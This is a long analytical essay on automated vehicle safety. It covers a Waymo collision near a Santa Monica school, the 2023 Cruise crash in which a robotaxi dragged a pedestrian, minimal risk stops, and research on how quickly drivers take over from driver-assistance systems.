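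If the taxi had been travelling at 15 mph instead of 17 and had braked as promptly and as hard, it would have stopped before reaching the girl. This result hardly depends on how hard the taxi braked. Steady braking over a given distance reduces the square of the speed by the same amount, whatever the starting speed. The taxi slowed from 17 to 6 mph, so the square of its speed fell from 289 to 36, a drop of 253. The square of 15 is only 225, so the same braking would have brought the taxi to a stop in a shorter distance.

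The taxi hit her where the speed limit was 25 mph, about 40 feet (12 metres) after leaving a stretch of the school zone with a limit of 15 mph. It could have obeyed both limits. If the girl appeared 7.4 metres before the point of impact, the car was by then almost 5 metres past the slower stretch. It could have left that stretch at exactly 15 mph and reached 17 mph by accelerating gently, at about 1.3 m/s². The lower limit nearby is therefore not enough to show that the car was probably speeding moments before the collision, which is what Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* argues. Only the car's speed record can settle whether it was speeding.

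NHTSA opened its investigation on 28 January into whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" so close to a school at drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles nearby. That is a broader question than whether the car obeyed the speed limit. Waymo's comparison starts when the girl comes into view, but NHTSA is also interested in what the car did before that. No motion-prediction model could have forecast her path while she was hidden, but a driver can expect that there may be children out of sight near a school at half past eight.

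A car that predicts a child might run out must still choose a speed. The earlier calculation for hidden pedestrians assumes that someone emerges 1.5 metres from the car's path. Under that assumption, a car doing 17 mph can always avoid a person who walks out at up to about 1.4 m/s, but it would have to slow to 3 mph to guarantee avoiding a child running at 2.5 m/s. Avoiding the collision in Santa Monica would have required much less slowing, because the girl appeared several metres ahead. A car that slows to 13 or 15 mph near schools would not be guaranteed to avoid every child, but it would avoid some of the collisions that happen at 17 mph.

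Police noted that the girl had crossed away from an available crosswalk and an on-duty crossing guard, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press article *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school*. Where she crossed is relevant to who had priority, but it is a weak reason for failing to predict her crossing, because children often take the shortest way to a school gate.

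NHTSA later asked Waymo how its cars recognise school zones and detect and classify children and groups of children. The public text of Waymo's reply includes the questions but not the answers, so outsiders cannot check whether the car treated that street differently from any other. The NTSB had not yet determined a probable cause when it published its account in March. In November, after NHTSA opened another investigation into how Waymo's cars behave around school buses, Albeu's *SHBA-ja heton Waymo-n pasi robotaksitë dyshohet se nuk ndalojnë pranë autobusëve shkollorë* (2026) reported that the regulator was still investigating the Santa Monica collision separately.

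### When another driver hits the automated car

In many other crashes, the automated car was stationary or keeping to its lane when a human driver hit it. Much of what the public knows about these crashes comes from reports that companies must file under NHTSA's Standing General Order, and the companies write the descriptions themselves. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), a copy of Waymo's filing on Santa Monica, includes a warning that involvement in a crash does not establish fault and is not a safety finding by NHTSA.

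One of these filings describes a real crash similar to Goodall's example, in which a truck hits a car waiting at a red light. The Machine Record, a register of incidents involving robots, reproduces Waymo's report of the crash, which happened in Scottsdale, Arizona, in June 2026. Shortly before three in the morning, a Waymo was waiting at a red light in a left-turn lane. According to the company, an SUV approached from behind at high speed, moved left across two lanes into the Waymo's lane, swerved back to the right and hit the Waymo's rear right side. An ambulance took the SUV's driver to hospital with serious injuries.

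Even a perfect prediction might not have helped. The report doesn't give the SUV's speed, but if it was travelling at 100 km/h and its path became clear when it was 50 metres away, it would have arrived in 1.8 seconds. In that time, a car that accelerated at 3 m/s² after a half-second delay would have moved about 2.5 metres, roughly half its own length. The car would also have been driving towards a junction against a red light.

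On 26 July 2026, a driver in Los Angeles hit a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard, then crossed the double yellow lines and hit the front left of a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to The Machine Record's *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard*. RSS assumes that an oncoming driver who drifts will do so gently and correct in time, but a driver who has just hit someone may not. Under RSS, the Waymo would be blameless if it responded properly, but Waymo reported that two of its riders said they were injured, and one went to hospital.

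Waymo's filing on that crash lists the pedestrian's injury as serious, but the television station ABC7, citing police, reported that she was critically injured and that four other people were treated at the scene for pain. ABC7 also reported that the cause was still under investigation. A company's filing is often the first detailed description of a crash, but it may be incomplete, and Waymo states in its reports that it may correct them later.

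Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 serious crashes that Waymo reported between mid-August 2025 and mid-March 2026. In 48 of them, or 62 per cent, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. Half of those happened while the Waymo was stopped at a stop sign or traffic light. Another 13 happened while it was moving, six while it was giving way to a pedestrian or another vehicle, and four after it had stopped for a passenger. Understanding AI concludes that Waymo could probably not have prevented most of the 78 crashes.

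That conclusion is strongest for the 24 cars at signs and lights, which had an obvious reason to be stopped. When someone runs into the back of a moving car, it also matters whether that car braked suddenly for no good reason. To judge these cases, an investigator would need the Waymo's speed and braking record as well as the company's description.

The 62 per cent figure also doesn't measure how dangerous it is to drive behind Waymo's cars, because if a fleet causes very few crashes, those caused by others will make up most of its total. According to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, NHTSA's database was meant mainly for tracking defects and enforcing recalls, and companies do not have to report the miles they drive.

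Some of these crashes happen because human drivers mispredict the automated car. In a filing copied by Platform Aeronaut, a Waymo moved off when a light turned green and then stopped for a pedestrian on the marked crossing. The driver behind, who had also been waiting at the light, drove into the back of it. The filing does not explain why, but the driver may have seen the green light, expected the car in front to keep going and looked elsewhere. The Waymo was right to stop, and it could not make the driver behind notice in time.

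### People who learn that the car will yield

People react to the car, so acting on a prediction about them can help make it come true. If the model predicts that a pedestrian might cross, the car slows down, and she may cross because she sees it slowing. She might have waited if the car had kept its speed.

A cautious car is vulnerable to the freezing robot problem, in which people learn to step in front of a vehicle that always gives way. Drivers may also pull out in front of an automated car when they would have waited for a human-driven one.

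There is little experimental evidence that pedestrians would take advantage of autonomous cars. A few pedestrians in Soni and Fox's trial deliberately tested the person who held the stop control, but they were facing a very slow vehicle and knew that someone was watching out for their safety, so their behaviour cannot show how often people would take advantage of a car travelling at 50 km/h.

Crash reports reveal little about whether pedestrians step out because they trust automated cars, since there is nothing to report when the car stops as expected. Researchers would have to film the same crossings over months or years and compare how large a gap people accept in front of automated and human-driven cars. They would also need to allow for differences in driving style, because someone who crosses in front of a robotaxi may just be using the longer gap it leaves, and might do the same with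 any careful driver.

People could also adapt in ways that make the roads safer. A driver who has learned that robotaxis stop fully for pedestrians may leave more room behind them, which would have prevented the collision at the green light. A car that brakes smoothly and early is also easier to follow than one that delays braking until the need to stop is certain. Early braking gives the people behind a cue, as a cyclist does by looking over her shoulder before turning.

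Pedestrians are also harder to predict when they adapt to automated cars. A model trained mostly on recordings of human-driven traffic learns how people behave around human drivers. If pedestrians become bolder around automated cars, the model will underestimate how likely they are to step out. Retraining it on new recordings from the fleet can correct this, but only after people's behaviour has changed. The correction may then change their behaviour again. If the updated car slows earlier for anyone near the kerb, some pedestrians will learn that they can stop it by standing there.

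## Whether stopping is a safe response to failure

A car that has lost a sensor or cannot interpret its surroundings usually stops. No signal holds back the traffic behind it, so it depends on every approaching driver to notice it and brake or steer round it.

### From a fault to a standstill

A car reaches a minimal risk condition (the new UN rules use "mitigated risk condition") through a minimal risk manoeuvre, which brings it to a stop. *Intelligent transport systems* (2024), a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), gives three examples of triggers for the manoeuvre: a component fails, the car is about to leave its operational design domain, or, at Level 3, the driver does not take over when asked.

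Suppose a car loses one of its cameras on a motorway. The system must detect the loss and then choose a stop that the remaining parts can carry out. In a straight stop, the car only brakes. In an in-lane stop, it also steers to stay in its lane, which matters on a bend. To stop on the shoulder, it may have to change lanes, so it needs to know what is beside and behind it. Once the car has stopped, another function keeps it there. The system cannot return to normal driving by itself after the manoeuvre has started. If the whole driving system fails, a separate vehicle function stops the car.

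The standard covers how the car should slow down, with the aim of making the safest stop the car can achieve, which is usually not the quickest. It doesn't cover how to detect failures because, as ISO explains, the industry has not agreed on how to classify the many cases that can trigger a manoeuvre.

Gentle braking reduces the gap that a following driver needs to avoid a collision, but it keeps a faulty car moving for longer. Suppose two cars are travelling at 50 km/h, and the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s². If the car in front also brakes at 7 m/s², the driver behind needs a gap of 21 metres. If it brakes at 2 m/s², a little over 3 metres is enough. At 110 km/h, however, a car braking at 2 m/s² takes 15 seconds and 233 metres to stop, possibly while still affected by the fault that made it brake.

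Remotely driven cars have a similar problem when the radio link drops. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier simulations in which such a car braked in a straight line on an urban road with another vehicle behind it. The researchers varied how hard the car braked and how quickly the driver behind reacted, and concluded that braking this way was unsafe under their assumptions.

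### Stationary cars on fast roads

A car that has stopped in a motorway lane is still at risk of being hit from behind. A driver who approaches it at 110 km/h, reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 113 metres to stop. If she notices the car from 80 metres away, she hits it at 77 km/h, and if she notices it from 60 metres, she hits it at 98 km/h. With the same speed and reaction time, a heavy lorry that brakes at 5 m/s² needs 139 metres. The driver may well notice late, because a stationary car looks much like a moving one from a distance, and a vehicle in between may hide it.

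Two drivers died on American freeways in October 2025 after their Teslas had stopped in traffic lanes. At about 9:25 p.m. on 6 October, a 2020 Model 3 was stopped in the centre eastbound lane of Interstate 4 in Seminole County, Florida. Electrek's *Tesla driver who died when his car stopped on highway* reports that a lorry driver tried to avoid it but clipped its rear, hit a guardrail and overturned. The impact pushed the Tesla into the side of a second lorry. The Tesla's driver, a 43-year-old man, died at the scene. FOX 35 Orlando's *1 dead after crash between 2 tractor trailers, Tesla on I-4* (2025) reported that the Florida Highway Patrol did not know why he had stopped.

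The other crash happened just after 3 a.m. on 31 October in Mesa, Arizona. According to Popa, a Ford F-350 pickup ran into the back of a 2020 Model 3 that had stopped on the eastbound Loop 202.

Electrek linked both crashes to reports Tesla filed with NHTSA. In the Florida case, the city, month, model and outcome match, and the time in the filing is within minutes of the police account. Tesla reported each car's speed as 0 mph and its driver assistance as "Verified Engaged". But it redacted the description of each crash, the software version and whether the system was approved for that road, so the public cannot tell whether the cars were using Autopilot or Full Self-Driving.

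The filings also don't establish that the software stopped the cars. Tesla's systems have a history of phantom braking, in which a car brakes for an obstacle that isn't there, and Electrek calls this an obvious possible cause. A medical emergency is another possibility. TechRadar's *Tesla Autopilot and FSD face fresh scrutiny after two fatal freeway crashes* notes that the reporting rule covers any crash in which driver assistance was on within 30 seconds of impact. A filing alone is therefore weak evidence of what caused the stop.

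The crashes show how dangerous a live lane is for a stationary car, whatever made it stop. They aren't evidence of how well a driverless car chooses where to stop, because both cars had Level 2 systems, which leave the response to a failure to the driver.

### Minimal risk and acceptable risk

A minimal risk condition is only the least dangerous state that the car can reach, and the risk may still be unacceptable. Stolte and colleagues therefore distinguish it from a safe state, in which the risk is below an accepted threshold. They found that industry documents use the terms inconsistently. A draft of ISO 21448 treated them as equivalent, while the technical report ISO/TR 4804 distinguishes them. A manufacturer who treats them as equivalent can call a car safe simply because it has stopped as designed.

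In an essay for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith asks when a stop in a live lane should count as a minimal risk condition. In one of his examples, a driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic and the car cannot reach the shoulder. In another, a blizzard or a crash suddenly blocks a narrow road. He would accept the stop in both cases because even a perfectly working driving system could do no better.

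Smith's third car hits a deer and loses critical sensors. It can no longer detect whether the way to the shoulder is clear, so stopping in the lane may again be its best option. But the shoulder is free and the rest of the car still works, so the driving system itself is the reason the car can't get there. Smith therefore says that the system has failed to reach the condition people should expect of it, even if the failure is forgivable.

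Without this distinction, a manufacturer could meet the requirement by building a less capable car. If a minimal risk condition is whatever state the system can reach, a car that can only stop in its own lane will always achieve one. It would then qualify for Level 4, even though a feature that stops in its lane when the driver fails to take over is the standard example of Level 3.

Smith admits that it is hard to distinguish the driving system from the rest of the vehicle. For example, a brake actuator could belong to either. His test also assesses the design rather than the danger. The car with the broken driveshaft passes and the car that hit the deer fails, but if both are standing in the same lane in the same traffic, a lorry is equally likely to hit either of them, and on a busy motorway neither is in a safe state.

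### Lane, shoulder or a better place

Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, compare what a car can do after it has stopped. It can stay where it is, return to traffic, or "limp" at reduced speed to the shoulder, a motorway exit or a parking area. They write that the hard shoulder is usually the least risky place to stop on a motorway and that a traffic lane is usually unsafe. On urban and rural roads, stopping in a lane is less risky because traffic is slower and drivers are more used to stopped vehicles.

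Moving a damaged car also has risks. It could swerve into the next lane and stop somewhere worse, or a remote operator helping it could lose the connection halfway. Drivers who have seen the car standing still may also expect it to stay there.

Whether a failing car should stop in its lane or limp to the shoulder depends on how long it would wait for help. Suppose, for illustration, that a car standing in a motorway lane has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being hit each minute, that the chance on the shoulder is 1 in 50,000, and that limping there carries a one-off risk of 1 in 500. If help takes 20 minutes, the risk is about 2 per cent for staying in the lane and 0.24 per cent for moving and then waiting on the shoulder. Moving is safer if help would take more than about two minutes. On a quiet street, where the lane might be as safe as the shoulder, moving would only add risk.

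Nobody has good values for these probabilities, and Kröger and Brettin say their ranking is only illustrative. They also warn that a shoulder stop may not stay safe as traffic changes. Even if the fault clears, an operator may leave the car on the shoulder, because pulling out into fast traffic from a standstill can be more dangerous than waiting.

### The Cruise collision in San Francisco

In October 2023, a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, pulled out of its lane towards the kerb in San Francisco when it should have stayed where it was. The two companies hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and Cruise (2024) filed the firm's report with the California Public Utilities Commission. The engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the technical causes. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined the two accounts into a single timeline.

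At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October, the empty Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan waited side by side at a red light at Fifth and Market Streets. After their light turned green, a woman stepped onto the crossing on the far side of the junction against a "Do Not Walk" signal. During the 2.6 seconds she was in the Cruise car's lane, the car accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph (9 to 22 km/h) because its software predicted that she would be out of the way when it arrived. Koopman argues that this may have broken a California rule requiring drivers to slow down for a pedestrian on a crossing.

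She left the lane in time, but oncoming traffic blocked her way and she stopped in front of the Nissan. The paths the Cruise car predicted for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision, but its software did not account for possible collisions between other road users. The Nissan's driver hit her at 21.7 mph (35 km/h) without braking first, and later fled. About two seconds after the impact, she entered the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet (6.6 metres) ahead of it.

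The Cruise car was travelling at 18.4 mph (30 km/h). According to Exponent, it could have avoided the woman if it had started to brake at once. At a braking rate of 8 m/s², the brakes would have had to act within about 0.3 seconds. With a delay of half a second, the car would still have hit her at about 12 mph. It sent its braking command only a quarter of a second before it reached her, hit her at 18.6 mph, and ran over her with its left front wheel.

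The car stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact and began to pull over one-twentieth of a second later. Its collision detection had wrongly classified the impact as a side collision, and clearing the lane is normally sensible after a side collision. The car dragged the woman, who was trapped underneath, about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h).

The car stopped only because the pedestrian's body resisted its movement, causing one wheel to spin, which the software registered as a motion problem. Otherwise it might have dragged her up to 100 feet. It slowed to a halt 8.8 seconds after first hitting her. Her feet and lower legs were visible to a camera on the left side throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never identified them as part of a person.

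Cruise's remote staff in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over. One of them later recalled seeing the pedestrian thrown onto the bonnet. If the car had waited for someone to look at the video, that person would probably have kept it still. On a city street with a speed limit of 25 mph, waiting a few seconds does little harm. After a light scrape on a motorway, the same wait would leave the car in a dangerous place, so designers cannot program every car to stay still after a collision. The car needs to identify what it has hit, or at least detect when it cannot.

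Exponent found no hardware or software failure. The car worked as Cruise had designed it to, and the design did not handle a person under the car. In its recall notice to NHTSA, Cruise acknowledged that its software could make a car pull over when it should stay stopped.

Quinn Emanuel's report mainly concerns what Cruise told officials afterwards. By the morning of 3 October, more than 100 employees knew that the car had dragged the woman. Cruise's representatives did not mention the dragging in meetings that day with the mayor's office, NHTSA and California's Department of Motor Vehicles. They played or tried to play the full video and expected officials to ask about it, but poor internet connections probably kept some from seeing the video properly. The Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus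 them" attitude to regulators, but said the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead.

The firm reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors, but no regulators. Smith (2024) points out that GM was also a client and that the report contains nothing about GM's internal discussions. These limits matter most for the finding about intent, which relies largely on what Cruise's own people remembered. The account of the collision sequence is based on video and vehicle data, although Exponent published only a redacted version of its analysis, which Koopman had to use.

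The report also stresses that the collision would not have happened if the Nissan had not hit the woman first. Koopman calls this narrowly true, but argues that other people's mistakes are a normal part of driving, so a driverless car must respond reasonably to the great majority of them. The Nissan's driver put her in front of the Cruise car, but had no part in the decision to drive on with her underneath.

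### Cars that stop in the way

A stopped car can also do harm without hitting anyone. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects 11 publicly reported incidents and sorts them by which part of the system needed improvement: perception, planning or control (the part that carries out the planned movement). Most incidents fall into two of these categories.

| Category | Incidents | Example |
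|---|---|---|
| Control and planning | 3 | Robotaxis repeatedly stop in San Francisco traffic lanes and block buses and trams |
| Perception and planning | 2 | A robotaxi stops near a fatal shooting in Austin, Texas, and obstructs an ambulance |
| Perception and control | 2 | The Cruise car drags a pedestrian |
| Control only | 2 | About ten robotaxis stop at once in San Francisco's North Beach district and block narrow streets |
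| Planning only | 1 | Cars in Austin pull over in severe weather and partly block traffic, including at a ramp |
| Perception only | 1 | Driverless cars drive through emergency scenes and into downed wires |

The collection draws on news reports, official complaints and a legislative hearing, so it cannot show how often such incidents happen. Some entries are not about stopping, and one is about a food delivery robot. The collection does show that a car's designers may count a stop as a success when nobody hits the car, even if the stop delays an ambulance just behind it by minutes.

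Tandon and colleagues want cars to recognise police officers and firefighters and to follow their gestures and spoken instructions. This would help when an officer or firefighter is nearby and the car can still move. It would not have helped with the ten cars in North Beach if they could no longer drive.

Many cars can stop at once, as they did in North Beach and again in December 2025, when robotaxis halted during a power cut in San Francisco. Tandon and colleagues mention cars that stopped abruptly in a power cut and forced human drivers to swerve round them. One tow truck or remote operator can deal with a single stopped car, but a power cut can affect a whole district, and each car that stops makes it harder for the others to get through. If 60 cars need help at the same moment and six operators spend two minutes on each, the last car blocks its street for 20 minutes. Testing one car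 at one dark traffic light would not reveal this problem.

### What happens after the stop

Kröger and Brettin list nearly 30 reasons why a car might carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre. Some are faults or disturbances within the operational design domain, such as a power failure, a lost radio link, sudden ice or passengers who interfere with the controls. In other cases, the car reaches the limits of that domain. The remaining reasons are events that the designers did not foresee, or that were more extreme than they assumed. The list covers privately owned cars, and Kröger and Brettin do not claim that it is complete.

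What should happen next depends on why the car stopped. If it stopped for heavy rain, it may be able to continue when the rain ends. A car with a failed power supply may need a tow truck, while one that has lost only a backup supply might still be able to drive somewhere safer. Someone has to find out the cause, and in many designs that person is a remote operator.

The operator has to understand the situation inside and outside the car, talk to the passengers if necessary, and check that the cause of the stop has gone. He must then decide whether to leave the car where it is, send it back into traffic or move it somewhere else. He often depends on the car's own cameras and diagnostics, which may be what failed. He may also have to make this difficult decision suddenly, after a quiet hour of watching several cars. Kröger and Brettin expect operators to make mistakes, though fewer as they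 gain experience. They find it paradoxical to rely on people here, because cars were automated to remove human error.

Kröger and Brettin's main finding about regulation is that few rules cover what happens after the car stops. Under European Union law, a fully automated car may leave a minimal risk condition only after its own checks, an on-board operator or a remote operator has confirmed that the cause is gone. The law leaves the procedure to the manufacturer's operating manual. Kröger and Brettin found no rules for removing a car whose fault remains, or for a car that has lost only part of its equipment. National rules differ. In Germany, a remote operator may have to suggest another manoeuvre if the car requests one. In Switzerland, only a driver at the scene may move a car that cannot move itself.

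Requiring confirmation before a car drives on would not necessarily have protected the woman in San Francisco. The Cruise car first stopped by emergency braking, then pulled over as its minimal risk manoeuvre. A rule that applies only after that manoeuvre would have come too late, so regulators would also need to specify when a car may move after a collision.

Kröger and Brettin explored what could follow a stop by asking up to eight knowledgeable participants a series of yes-or-no questions about each of five reasons for stopping. In most cases, the car could stop as intended. In some, it would have driven on in breach of traffic rules or outside its design limits. The exercise gives no probabilities, but it found cases in which an operator has only unacceptable options, because the car is in a dangerous place and moving it is also dangerous.

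They suggest avoiding such cases by letting a car drive only where it could stop with acceptable risk. Brettin and colleagues apply the same principle to remote driving. Since nobody can guarantee a radio link, they would allow remote driving only where the car can bring itself to an adequate stop if the link fails. For example, a car that calls an operator to guide it through roadworks must be able to stop there without hitting the workers if the connection drops. The principle would make stops safer, but it could keep automated cars off long bridges and motorways with no hard shoulder.

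### Backups and what they cannot cover

The alternative is to build the car to be fail-operational, so that it can nearly always reach a good stopping place. With a second power supply, a second steering motor and overlapping sensors, it can drive to the next exit after a failure. In Smith's example of the deer, a spare set of sensors on another part of the car could have guided it to the shoulder.

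A second power supply could make it far rarer for a car to be stranded. Suppose a power supply fails once in 100,000 hours, and each car in a fleet of 10,000 drives 10 hours a day. With one supply per car, a car somewhere in the fleet loses all power about once a day. With two, a car is stranded only if the second supply fails before the car reaches a safe place. If reaching one takes five minutes and the failures are independent, a car in the fleet is stranded about once in 1,600 years.

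As with Mobileye's two sensing systems, though, a single cause, such as flooding or a shared design flaw, can affect both supplies. If one failure in 100 disables both at once, some car in the fleet loses all power about every 100 days. That is a hundred times less often than with a single supply, but far more often than once in 1,600 years. A third supply of the same design would hardly help, because the shared cause would disable it too. Kröger and Brettin point to the nuclear industry, which learned to use emergency diesel generators of different designs for this reason. Different designs cost more and make the whole system more complex and harder to check.

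Backups are also of little use when the parts they duplicate are still working. The Cruise car had working brakes, steering and power when it dragged a woman along the street.

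## Whether a supervising driver can take over in time

The backup for a driver-assistance system is a person, who works completely differently from the system. At Level 2 that person must supervise all the time, while at Level 3 they only need to respond when the system alerts them. Drivers may respond too late to a warning or, when the car gives none, fail to notice that it is making a mistake. Most takeover experiments measure how people respond to a warning, but at Level 2 the driver often has to act without one.

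### From the warning to the first action

A driver who hears a warning while reading a message has to look up, understand what is happening on the road, decide what to do and act. Suppose that understanding takes one second and each of the other steps takes half a second. The car then travels 35 metres at 50 km/h, or 83 metres at 120 km/h, in the 2.5 seconds before the driver brakes or steers. In practice the steps overlap, and the driver may take hold of the wheel before knowing what the danger is.

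Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles on takeovers. They measure takeover time from the warning to the driver's first deliberate input. Researchers usually count an input as deliberate once the steering wheel has turned more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal has moved more than 10 per cent.

Takeover times vary widely. Zhang and colleagues (2019), whose analysis the review includes, collected 520 cases from earlier research and found an average of 2.72 seconds, but the averages in individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, the average was only 1.14 seconds, probably partly because those cars had test drivers whose job was to watch the road.

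| Time before the driver acts | Where the figure comes from | Distance at 50 km/h | Distance at 120 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.14 s | Average in manufacturers' reports | 16 m | 38 m |
| 2.72 s | Average across published studies | 38 m | 91 m |
| 4.33 s | Average for older drivers who were reading | 60 m | 144 m |
| 19.79 s | Highest average in any study | 275 m | 660 m |

If a driver takes the average 2.72 seconds to take over and then brakes at 7 m/s², the car needs 52 metres to stop from 50 km/h and 170 metres from 120 km/h. A car that brakes by itself after half a second needs 21 and 96 metres from the same speeds.

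Traffic can affect takeover time more than what the driver was doing before the warning. In an experiment by Körber and colleagues (2016), young drivers took 2.58 seconds to take over in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. A phone conversation added between 0.1 and 0.4 seconds. But a conversation leaves the eyes free, and other tasks may add more time. When Li and colleagues (2018) had people read before the warning, younger drivers took 3.61 seconds on average and older drivers took 4.33. The two experiments differ too much to compare directly, and the drivers in the second faced no immediate danger, so some may have taken their time.

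Averages also don't show how long the slowest drivers take, and those drivers are most at risk. Takeover times usually have a long tail, with most people close to the average and a few far above it. The older readers' times had a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds. If those times followed a lognormal distribution, which is common for such data, about one in twelve older readers needed more than 7 seconds.

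These experiments often use a time budget of seven seconds between the warning and the point where the car reaches the limit of what it can handle. Gold and colleagues (2013) found that even with that budget, drivers at 120 km/h had a poor grasp of the situation. Researchers have recommended budgets from 5 to 15 seconds. Using data from ten of the experiments, Liang and colleagues calculate that the recommended budget leaves drivers an average of 6 seconds after their first input, more than twice the time they took to make it.

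More time does not always help, because drivers may dismiss a very early warning as a false alarm. Liang and colleagues therefore suggest adapting the time budget to the situation. Before asking the driver to take over, the car would predict how long that driver needs at that moment and add a buffer. They consider steering sensors, pedal sensors and gaze tracking ready for this use, but treat measurements of the driver's mental state, such as heart rate, as optional and still needing work.

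A long warning also requires the car to recognise trouble early. At 120 km/h, a 7-second warning means recognising the trouble from 233 metres away. If it is a stationary vehicle, a car that can recognise it from that distance could stop without the driver's help. Long warnings are most useful for limits that the car can foresee, such as the end of a motorway or the start of roadworks. They are least likely when someone steps into the road or the software has misjudged the scene.

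### After the first action

A driver who swerves without checking the next lane has taken over quickly but may cause a crash. In Gold's experiment, drivers given 5 seconds to take over acted after 2.10 seconds on average, compared with 2.89 seconds for drivers given 7 seconds. Liang and colleagues report that having less time makes drivers respond faster but drive worse, because they overreact.

Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected recordings of 16,446 takeovers on real roads by 364 drivers of cars with Level 2 systems. The recordings came from equipment based on openpilot, open-source driver-assistance software, but in about two-thirds of them the manufacturer's own system was driving. Each recording covers the ten seconds before the system switched off and the ten seconds after.

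Wang and Zhou checked the videos to exclude cases in which the driver just wanted to turn, change lanes or stop at a light, which left 6,206 takeovers. In about two-thirds of those that involved braking or steering, the driver began to act before the system switched off, typically by less than a tenth of a second.

They then looked at time to collision, which is the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which it is closing. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing in on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5 per cent of these, the time to collision fell lower in the next five seconds than it had in the previous five. When drivers braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the system switched off.

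This does not mean that nearly four in five drivers braked badly. If *s* is the gap, *c* the closing speed and *b* the rate at which braking reduces the closing speed, the time to collision changes at the rate

−1 + *s·b*/*c*²

and so keeps falling until *b* exceeds *c*²/*s*. Suppose the gap is 30 metres and closing at 10 m/s, so that the time to collision is 3 seconds. If the driver reduces the closing speed by 2 m/s every second, the car stops closing in after 5 seconds with 5 metres to spare. On the way, the time to collision falls to about 2.2 seconds before it rises again. A driver can therefore respond adequately while the danger, by this measure, is still growing.

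However, the margin for a late or weak response is small. Wang and Zhou estimate that half of the closing conflicts took more than 2.1 seconds to resolve and about a quarter took more than 5 seconds. They also reviewed 749 of the more dangerous takeovers. In 323 of these, the car was closing rapidly on a vehicle ahead, and in 40 per cent of those 323, the time to collision fell below 2 seconds after the takeover.

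Wang and Zhou's study gives some support for relying on drivers. It covered 1,887 approaches to a vehicle ahead, and in 308 of them the driver took over within three seconds. Wang and Zhou used the drivers' own braking to model how a person would have approached the vehicle, and compared this with what the assisted car did. Drivers were more likely to take over when the car was closing in faster than the model predicted, so at least some of them noticed that it was braking too late. The study does not establish how often drivers should have taken over but didn't.

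*When Context Dominates* (Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues, 2026) used a simulator to measure how long the whole manoeuvre takes, testing 38 drivers with an average age of 28. A spoken message told them to take control when a pedestrian had entered the road and stopped, or when a crashed or stationary vehicle was blocking the left lane. Before the message, they had been doing nothing else, talking, or performing a memory task in which they compared each item they heard with the one two places earlier.

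The time from the driver's first input until the danger had passed averaged about 15 seconds in the pedestrian scene and about 8.6 seconds in the blocked-lane scene. Drivers also braked harder and less steadily for the pedestrian. Neither the conversation nor the memory task had a statistically significant effect on this time.

These results do not show that distraction is harmless. Azimi and colleagues started timing at the driver's first input, so they did not measure any delay before it, and they excluded trials in which the driver made no input. Both tasks also left the driver's eyes free. The layout of the scenes may explain part of the difference between them, because a driver can get past a blocked lane without stopping but may have to wait for a pedestrian who stands still.

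Surprisingly, drivers said that the takeover took less effort after the memory task than after doing nothing. The task may have kept them alert, whereas supervising a car that drives well gives a person very little to do.

### Mistakes without a warning

Without a warning, the driver has to recognise the software's mistake while there is still time to correct it, and many mistakes look like normal driving at first. Suppose a car approaches a stationary queue at 120 km/h, and its software normally brakes gently, at 3 m/s². It should start to slow 185 metres before the queue. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s² needs 129 metres to stop. If the car doesn't slow when it should, he has 1.7 seconds to recognise the failure before it is too late to stop short of the queue.

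At 50 km/h in town, a supervising driver has no time to wait and see whether the car will brake for a queue of traffic. The software should start to brake 32 metres before the queue, but the driver needs 35 metres to react and stop. If he waits for the car to brake and it doesn't, he hits the queue at about 21 km/h. To be certain of stopping, he would have to intervene before the car had done anything wrong, and nearly every time it would have braked by itself.

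The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the general problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which dealt mainly with industrial plants. She wrote that designers automate a process because they consider people unreliable, but leave people to handle whatever the designers could not automate. The operator must then watch for rare failures, which people do badly. Operators also lose practice in controlling the process by hand, although they have to take over when it is behaving abnormally and controlling it takes more skill than usual.

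People tend to get worse at noticing rare signals the longer they watch for them, a decline called the vigilance decrement. Norman Mackworth (1948) measured it while investigating why military radar operators missed signals. He had people spend two hours watching a pointer that moved round a dial in small, regular steps and reporting its rare double steps. They missed about 16 per cent of these in the first half hour and between 26 and 28 per cent in each later half hour. A road offers more to look at than Mackworth's dial, so drivers may miss fewer hazards, but a long motorway journey with working driver assistance is also monotonous.

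Automation complacency occurs when people check a system less because it has usually been right, even if they are not tired or bored. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested this with a simplified flight simulator. Participants steered and managed fuel while an automatic system dealt with engine faults, some of which it missed. They caught about 82 per cent of the system's failures when its reliability varied from one period to the next, but about 33 per cent when its reliability was constant. They caught nearly all the failures when watching the engines was their only task.

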